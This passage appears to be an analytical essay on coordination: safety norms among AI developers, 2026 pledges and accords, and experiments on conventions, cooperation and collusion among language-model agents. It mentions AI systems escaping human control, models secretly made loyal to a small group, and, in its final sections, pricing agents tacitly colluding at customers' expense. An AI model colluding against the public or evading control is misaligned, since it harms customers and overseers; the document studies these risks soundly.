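Most of this evidence also concerns factual and reasoning questions, and models may be less likely to share mistakes when they check each other's conduct. In Parikh's tests of coding agents, Claude Code always pointed out a user's mistaken claim and Codex never did. A user who paired the two on such tasks could expect Claude Code to point out the mistaken claims that Codex let pass, even if both would get the same exam questions wrong.

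## Agreeing on safety norms among many developers

Suppose several developers agree not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The tests take two months, so a rival that skips them can start selling its model sooner. Each developer is more willing to wait if it expects the others to wait, so the agreement is a norm and not only a set of private policies.

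Suppose each developer values the outcome at 10 if they all test, because accidents are rarer and customers trust the industry. If any rival skips the tests, a developer that tests gets 0, because it loses customers and still suffers from the accidents. A developer that skips the tests gets 6 whatever the others do. Testing is then the better choice for a developer that thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all the others will test.

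A developer's expectations about the others matter only because skipping the tests is worth less to it than general compliance. If skipping were worth 12 when all the others complied, a developer would do better by skipping the tests whatever it expected the others to do. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trust alone can't sustain a norm in that situation, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining developers who skip the tests.

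Even where trust could be enough to sustain a safety norm, a larger or more varied group of developers may find the norm harder to keep. More developers could hold out, a single rule may not suit every model, and compliance is harder to verify.

### More possible holdouts

If each of *n* developers breaks a norm with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 18.5% with four developers and 64% with twenty. For twenty developers to be as safe as four, each would have to cut its chance of a breach from 5% to about 1%.

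Developers who make this calculation may abandon the norm before anyone breaks it. In the testing example, a developer needs at least a 60% chance that all the others will comply. In a group of four, it puts that chance at 0.95³ = 86%, so it runs the tests. In a group of twenty, the chance that all nineteen others will comply falls to 38%, so it skips them. With these payoffs, the norm holds among ten developers but fails among eleven, even though each developer is as trustworthy as before.

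This calculation assumes that breaches are independent, and they probably aren't. A fall in investment or a rival's sudden advance could tempt many developers to break the norm at once. In the extreme case, either all twenty break it for the same reason or none does. The chance of a breach is then 5%, the same as for a single developer, but every breach involves all twenty. A developer that sees a rival skip the tests also has less reason to wait. Such imitation leaves the chance of a first breach at 64% but makes further breaches more likely.

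Breaches also differ in how dangerous they are. If only four of the twenty developers can train a model that would really help with a weapon, only their breaches matter for this norm, and the relevant figure is again 18.5%. That figure rises as falling costs let more developers train such a model. A norm about withholding a particular dangerous ability therefore involves more developers every year, unlike a norm about slowing down the frontier, which involves a small and fairly stable group.

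### Well-meaning developers who disagree

A harmful release can happen even if every developer cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which each member can take an action alone and does so only if it judges the action good for everyone. A harmful action still goes ahead if a single member overestimates its value by enough to judge it good. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

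Let *V* be the true value of releasing a model, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each of *N* developers estimates *V* with a random error and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead with a harmful release is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which *V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The middle column below shows the results. The other columns apply the same formula to developers whose judgements vary half as much and twice as much.

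| Developers | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 77% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 37% | 97% | over 99% |

Four developers who disagree widely about a release are nearly as likely to produce a harmful release as ten who disagree moderately. Wider disagreement can therefore do as much damage as a larger number of developers. This applies to differences in what developers believe about a release, not to differences in how their models behave.

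The model assumes that errors are independent and that the harm is the same whoever acts. Developers read much of the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated. If they all made the same error, the chance in the middle column would stay at 16% for any number of developers, though all of them would be ready to release at once. If commercial interest leads each of four developers to overestimate the value of a release by half a unit, however, the chance in the middle column rises from 50% to 77%. One developer may also release with safeguards that another would omit, in which case *V* depends on who acts.

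A developer that knows about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for when the true values of possible actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of two developers should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. They doubt that people can do such sums in practice, because real estimates rarely come as a single number, so they also suggest simpler norms, such as abiding by a majority vote. All these remedies fall under what they call the *principle of conformity*, under which each member should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action.

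Biologists once reached a similar agreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing the work.

A vote among AI developers would raise the problem of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote confined to those able to take an action may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action harmful. Under that rule, an organisation that decided against building advanced AI would have no vote on how fast others build it, and neither would the public. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding a member that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

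Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further than the original objection, arguing that the historical record does not support discouraging unilateral action. The objection is more persuasive for an employee who reveals a hidden danger than for a developer that releases an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model if the developer is wrong.

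The same mathematics applies when any one member can block a decision, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. If a useful agreement takes effect only when all twenty developers sign, and each wrongly refuses with probability 5%, it fails 64% of the time. Requiring unanimity in a large group is therefore risky. An agreement that takes effect once most of the important developers have signed avoids this risk, but it has to work with some developers outside it.

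### Writing a rule and checking it

Differences between models make a common rule harder to write. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can promise to withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but a developer of open-weight models can't keep that promise. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute may miss a small model distilled from a larger one. A right to inspect a model's written reasoning is useful for Olmo's Think variant, but much less useful for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning.

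Negotiators can avoid some of these problems by specifying an outcome, for example that no model may give useful help with a biological weapon. Such a rule applies to every kind of model but leaves each developer to decide what counts as useful help. OpenAI's models can respond very differently under one written specification, which suggests that developers could apply the same rule in very different ways.

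Rules also burden some developers more than others, so each has a reason to favour rules that its own models already satisfy. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic, which doesn't release its leading models' weights, had not signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. Developers who depend on distillation or on other people's weights would bear most of the burden of restricting either.

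Checking compliance takes more work as a group grows. If every developer checks every other, four developers form six pairs and twenty form 190. A shared auditor would need only one inspection per developer, but false accusations would still become more likely as the group grew. If the auditor wrongly accuses an honest developer in 2% of inspections, the chance of at least one false accusation in a round is 8% with four developers and 33% with twenty. Other developers who believe the accusation may stop complying, so a norm could collapse even if everyone had been following it.

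### How variety can help a norm spread

Variety can also help a norm get started, because some developers may be willing to go first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied groups in which each person joins an action once enough others have. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must join first. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each.

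Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to adopt outside testing. The first will adopt it unconditionally, the second once one other developer has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for all nine others. The first developer adopts it, each adoption leads to the next, and all ten end up adopting it.

Now suppose the developer that needed one other to adopt testing first needs two instead. The developer that needs no others still adopts testing, but no one joins it because the rest all need at least two others. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If all ten developers need three others, the average is lower, at 3, but none adopts testing because none will go first.

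Granovetter expressed the process as an equation. If *F*(*x*) is the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share that has joined by time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which means that everyone whose threshold the group has reached has already joined. He applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a normal distribution with a mean of 25. With the mean fixed, more variety in thresholds first raised participation and then lowered it. No more than about six people joined when the standard deviation was below about 12.2, nearly all 100 joined just above that value, and the number fell towards 50 as the thresholds spread further.

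These results are fragile because changing one developer's threshold can change how many others join. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, about half stop at zero or one participant. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such outcomes more predictable. For example, a developer that normally waits for two others might join after one, allowing the rest to follow.

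The spread of safety norms depends on how much developers vary in their willingness to join. Two developers whose models behave alike may still have very different thresholds for joining if one depends on public trust and the other on being first to market. More varied model behaviour would therefore help norms spread only if developers' willingness to join also became more varied.

The same reasoning shows how a norm of this kind can unravel, and why it depends most on the members who would keep to it alone. Suppose all ten developers, with thresholds from zero to nine, have joined, and each leaves if the number of others remaining falls below its threshold. If the developer that needs nine others drops out, the rest stay. But if the developer that needs no others drops out, the one that needs nine has only eight and leaves, then the one that needs eight leaves, and so on until nobody is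 left.

When each of the ten developers needs three others to join, the only problem is getting started, since each would be content to stay once the rest had joined. They could sign an agreement that takes effect once at least four have signed, or a government could bring them together to sign at the same time.

### What developers and governments agreed in 2026

Anthropic began the year with a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which came close to a threshold of zero. It dropped that pledge in February, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Both policies were unilateral, and the change showed how easily a developer can revise such a policy. The change would cause the unravelling just described only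 if other developers had made their own restraint depend on Anthropic's.

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers say that every company and country is under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

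On the day of publication, the letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total soon passed 1,200. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. These percentages are based on staff totals estimated from LinkedIn. Senior researchers at Meta also signed. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

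Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter therefore partly reflects what the companies were willing to support. It binds nobody, since the signers promised nothing about their own work and most can't make promises for their employers.

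The letter's wording probably helped attract so many signers. thezvi backed the letter and thought it was about as explicit as it could be without losing support. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that its mild language understated the danger. He objected, for instance, that "emerging risks" could mean either the break-ins that models had already carried out or a future in which machines displace humanity. People with different fears could sign the same sentence, but they might disagree about what would justify a slowdown.

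General support for pausing predates the July letter. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal to base pauses on tests of models' abilities, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged frontier developers to coordinate their pace, which they described as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But people who agree that developers should slow down may still disagree about who should go first. OpenAI's Geoff Penington, who signed the July letter, also warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

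Later in September two companies made a more concrete promise. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, followed by coordination across the industry and then between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to a report that month by the news agency ANI. This looks like the start of a threshold process, in which Anthropic joined unconditionally and OpenAI followed within days. However, Musk's post did not commit xAI to admitting evaluators, and the other two companies' pledges are backed only by their public statements.

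The White House accord at the end of September had more members. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They accepted internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

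Officials and the six companies agreed on a timeline at a meeting on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and would "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance. The controls include monitoring whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways.

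These deadlines require each company to have controls, but they don't define how much risk is too much or oblige any company to stop training or delay a release. This makes the accord easier for developers with very different models to accept, but it also makes it harder for them to tell whether their rivals are doing enough. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that the signers would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop audit standards. Until such standards exist, each company's auditor may check different things, so a favourable report on one company will only partly reassure the others.

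The five American developers with the largest known training runs all signed, so the accord has no obvious holdout among the leading American developers. Mistral and the Chinese developers are outside it. Since the best Chinese models are only months behind, an American developer that delayed a release to comply could still lose its lead to a company with no such obligation.

Governments began discussing this problem in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges about AI during trade consultations as candid and constructive. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also includes a channel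 for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On 10 November, before the US and Chinese presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide". Neither measure limits what developers may train. Direct alerts could still make a later agreement easier to keep, because each government would be less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate breach.

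The number of developers does not explain this record very well. Anthropic weakened its pledge when only about five developers were at the frontier of compute, and it tied the new version to its lead over competitors. The July letter also cites competitive pressure as a cause, along with a lack of tools for pacing the whole frontier. The number of developers may matter more for norms about dangerous abilities that many of them can reach, but the agreements of 2026 mostly concerned the largest companies, so they are a poor test of this possibility.

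### One Western project or several

If competition between companies makes norms fragile, one remedy is to combine the companies. Some proposals would have a single Western project develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. That project could adopt a safety rule without needing agreement among Western rivals. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought concluded that centralisation was probably harmful on balance, but stressed that it was very uncertain.

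One argument for having a single AI project is that competing projects may neglect safety in order to develop new capabilities before their rivals do. Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce this pressure but thinks the gain could be small, because teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between several. Rivals can also improve safety by examining each other's systems and by publishing safety research to look more responsible. Even regulation strict enough to stop companies racing would not amount to central control in Forethought's sense, because several organisations would still be training their own models.

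Another argument for having only one AGI project would apply even without a race. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a system that escapes human control, the chance that at least one does so rises to 23% with five projects. Supporters of several projects reply that more attempts also mean more chances of success. One careful project might find a method of controlling advanced AI and share it, or produce evidence of danger that convinces the others to stop. The disagreement is largely about whether a safe system could protect people from a dangerous one. If attack is much easier than defence, one failure outweighs several successes. It also matters whether a company would share a valuable discovery with its competitors, since a race gives it reasons not to.

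Combining Western AI development into a single American project could either increase or reduce the United States' lead over China. Pooling compute might extend the lead and so give the United States more time to slow down at a critical moment. But China might respond by centralising its own development, and bureaucracy and less innovation might slow the American project. A project meant to beat China might also be politically harder to pause.

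A single project presents fewer targets for model theft and can draw on government security, while a thief facing several projects needs to succeed against only one. If a thief has a 50% chance against one central project and a 33% chance against each of three separate projects, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the three loses its model. Forethought replies that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that a government could provide or require strong security for several companies.

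Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. A small group could find it easier to seize permanent control, for example by secretly making the project's models loyal to that group. Supporters can reply that a good design would reduce these dangers. Many companies could fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access to them, even though the base models would all come from one source. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a powerful project could ignore or reverse them, whereas several competing projects limit one another's power without anyone having to enforce a rule.

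The risk of concentrating power seems the strongest consideration against a single project, because the effects on China and on security are unclear. This risk is less decisive if a few companies would end up with most of the power anyway. Even with a single Western project, an agreement with China would still be needed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers having several countries develop AGI together. This could also remove the rivalry between countries, but only if those that might otherwise race agreed to join.

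## Conventions and cooperation among agents built on different models

Companies can take months to negotiate a norm, but their AI agents may meet only once, for a few seconds. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on delivery on "04/05", but one means 4 May and the other means 5 April. The goods will arrive on the wrong day. Either reading would work if both agents used it. This is a *coordination game*, in which the players want their choices to match and could match in more than one way. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works because everyone uses it.

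In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns an agent more points whatever the other does, so two agents can end up with 1 point each even if they predict each other perfectly, which would be enough for them to succeed in a coordination game.

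### Two agents that have never met

Two agents with no shared history and no way to talk can only choose what seems natural and hope the other does the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone a *focal point*. For example, people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 often say 1, 50 or 100. A language model learns in training which options stand out, so two copies of one model start with the same defaults, while two different models may not.

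Suppose model X picks option A 90% of the time and option B otherwise, and model Y picks A 20% of the time. If each agent chooses independently, the chance that two agents match is

P(match) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where *p* and *q* are their chances of picking A. Two copies of X match 82% of the time and two copies of Y match 68% of the time, but a mixed pair matches only 26% of the time. That is worse than the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

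The formula also equals ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), which is below one half only if the two models favour different options. If Y picked A 70% of the time, a mixed pair would match 66% of the time, more often than two copies of Y (58%). Models often favour the same option, as they did with "oak" in Parikh's census, and a mixed pair would usually match on such a question.

When models favour different options, the simplest remedy is to let them communicate. If X's agent announces that it will pick A, Y's agent has reason to pick A too, since neither gains from a mismatch. A shared protocol, such as a rule that all dates start with the year, makes the announcement unnecessary, but someone has to write it and every developer or user has to adopt it.

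Repeated play can also help. If X and Y keep choosing by their defaults until they match and then stick with that option, they have a 78% chance of matching within five rounds and a 95% chance within ten. But some natural ways of learning fail. If both agents always respond to a mismatch by switching to what the other just chose, they keep swapping options and never match.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well models coordinate without any of these aids. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison covered seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, with 90 runs per question and the options in varying order. They measured agreement with the *coordination index*, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same:

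CI = Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of answers and *mⱼ* is how many of them chose option *j*.

The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. When asked to coordinate, people mostly chose money, and two of them would have matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would have matched about 54% of the time. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people tended to choose 2000.

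Models from the same family coordinated better than the mixed set. More reasoning did not help the OpenAI models, which often produced a long argument and then picked the first option on the list, a strategy that fails if the partner sees the list in a different order. A shared instruction worked better. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all of them picked Saturday night from a list of times in the week, as people had. The instruction didn't help on every question, but it was much cheaper than retraining a model.

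### How a group settles on a convention

Larger groups of agents can develop a convention without anyone proposing it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with the *naming game*, in which random pairs of agents try to say the same name. Each population had 24 copies of a single model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. In each pairing, both agents chose from the same ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five pairings but was not told that it belonged to a group.

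Every population settled on a single letter, and all except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by the fifteenth round. Agents almost always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. Two agents paired only with each other could get stuck swapping letters this way, but these agents kept meeting new partners, which allowed a slightly more common letter to spread.

The populations also favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this *collective bias* in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half, so testing one agent at the start of the game would not have revealed the bias. By their third pairing they chose M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories.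 An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues then added a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other letter, to populations that had already settled on one. In earlier experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Here the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Conventions that the model disfavoured took fewer agents to overturn, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the disfavoured letter without any committed agents. Someone who controlled a few agents could therefore change the behaviour of some populations but not others.

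Critics argued that these results could come from data leakage, meaning that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study how populations of models behave in a well-established experiment, not to show that conventions arise under all conditions. Leakage could explain why the agents converged on one letter, but it explains less naturally why they preferred M to Q, since the theory of the game favours neither.

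The size of a group also affects which convention it adopts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible history. They then simulated populations too large to run with the models themselves. In small groups, chance early in the run could establish either word. In larger groups, chance effects averaged out, and beyond a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In an example from the preprint (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the share of GPT-4o populations settling on "African" over "White" rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew.

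Choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi converged on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Two companies that each run thousands of agents on a different model could therefore end up with incompatible conventions, even if the models gave similar answers when tested one at a time. But Ashery and colleagues, like Flint and colleagues, used copies of only one model in each population, so neither study shows what happens when such groups meet.

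### What happens when the groups meet

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, came closer to answering this by giving each model its own starting convention. In their main experiment, 24 agents played a naming game with three meaningless labels. Eight agents used a large model, eight a medium one and eight a small one, usually from the same family. Each agent began with a memory of 20 uses of its model's label. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The instructions offered no reward and did not mention agreement.

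The groups still tended to agree, and in all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With Google's Gemma 4, it won 78% of 108 trials, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a version with two labels and two sizes of model, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of trials, depending on the family.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly each model follows the majority of what it has heard. They give each model a weight *w* for this tendency. If *xₖ* is the share of all speech that uses label *k*, and *wₖ* is the weight of the model that started with that label, the share changes at the rate

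d*xₖ*/d*τ* = *xₖ*(*wₖxₖ* − Σ *wₗxₗ*²),

where *τ* is time, measured in the number of rounds it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. A label gains ground when its weighted share is above the average for the group. The fitted weights for Gemma 4 were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest. With equal shares of one third, the weighted shares are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84 and the average is 1.02, so at first the two larger models' labels gain at the expense of the smallest model's.

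In this equation, greater numbers can outweigh greater strength. If only the largest and smallest models are present, the smallest model's label wins once it makes up more than 3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 2.52) = 58% of what agents say, ignoring chance. This is only a prediction, since the main experiments used equal numbers of each model. If it holds, a cheap, widely used model could set conventions for a better one that few people use.

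The result most relevant to diversity comes from a test with three models of similar size from different families: Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to an even split. So these groups could agree on a convention without any one model's label reliably winning. However, two of the three models come from Alibaba, and the labels had no meaning. Agreement could be slower or less complete between groups that each have a learned preference, such as the groups that favoured "her" and "his".

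Results were similar on a harder task, the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one copy of xAI's Grok 3 Mini in teams otherwise made up of OpenAI's o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Older agents that learned the game through reinforcement learning did much worse with unfamiliar partners, probably because they had developed private conventions. Language models seem to start with more in common, though one pairing of models is weak evidence.

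### When cooperation has a cost

Different models can understand each other and still fail to cooperate in a social dilemma. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested every pairing of four models in several games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every pair of different models with at least 32 billion parameters cooperated fully. When one of these models was paired with a smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, the smaller model defected and the larger one defected in response, although the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves. Both effects were weaker when the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

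These failures come from the small model, which plays close to the self-interested strategy and would not cooperate with a copy of itself either. Diversity matters here because a larger variety of models is more likely to include one that defects. Strong models can defect too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in games about paying for a shared benefit. Cooperation is still the more common default. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards it in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, using models from three providers.

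In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of mixed groups, with one model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. A player that contributes its fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group when *p* is above one half.

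Four of the five models paid about their fair share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when the risk was zero and they could gain nothing by paying. They seem to have followed a default of splitting the cost equally, which was also implied in the instructions. A group of copies of one model looks cooperative under such a default, but its success doesn't show that the model would adapt to partners with a different default.

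In 1,500 further games, Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in every combination of seats. Players who each paid exactly their fair share often failed to reach the target because one partner stopped paying in the last round. Suppose five players pay 20 units each and the sixth pays 18, leaving the pool 2 units short. If the risk of losing what they kept is 90%, each of the five can expect to keep 2 units instead of 20. The sixth can expect 2.2, slightly more than its partners but almost 18 less than if it had paid its full share. Groups that paid more than they needed to could absorb a shortfall of this size.

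This example also shows why the effect of diversity varies. A partner that contributes too little can make a group miss its target if the others give exactly their fair share, but one that contributes too much can help a group reach a target it would otherwise miss. Mixed groups do worse when success depends on every member contributing and there is no slack. An operator could add slack by setting a higher target than the group needs, though some contributions would then be wasted.

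Over time, owners may replace agents that earn less with copies of those that earn more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated this within a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over and the group succeeded less often, because the agent that contributes least always earns the most in its own group. When groups were drawn at random from a population of 30, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk, where it benefited from being compared with agents whose groups had failed.

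Many other experiments used copies of a single model in each game. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) ran 108 games of ten agents this way, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) did the same with groups of three. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also had identical models on both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma games of *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), each model played either an agent with a matching configuration or a fixed strategy. These studies can show which models cooperate more with their own copies, but not how different models would interact with each other.

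### Agents that cooperate too well

Easy coordination can harm outsiders. Sellers who all keep their prices high can earn more than they would by competing, at their customers' expense. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers do it without an agreement. The sellers face a social dilemma, since each could gain for a while by undercutting the rest, but in this case the public is better off if cooperation fails.

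Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. They then varied one difference between the agents at a time:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value long-term profit | 22% |
| One valuing long-term profit, one short-term | 10% |
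| One with more data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. When all the sellers were patient copies of the same model, the premium rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Adding sellers can therefore make a market more competitive, even if they all use the same model.

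Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested models from different developers while keeping the number of sellers at four. He used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, ran each mixture 20 times for 200 rounds, and gave the agents no way to communicate. To measure collusion he compared the average profit *π* with the profit in a competitive market, *π*_N, and under a monopoly, *π*_M:

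*Δ* = (*π* − *π*_N) / (*π*_M − *π*_N).

A value of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion index *Δ* | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
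| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and together they settled almost exactly at the monopoly price. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a game where firms chose quantities instead of prices, and found broadly similar levels of collusion in pairs of models from different developers and pairs of copies of the same model.

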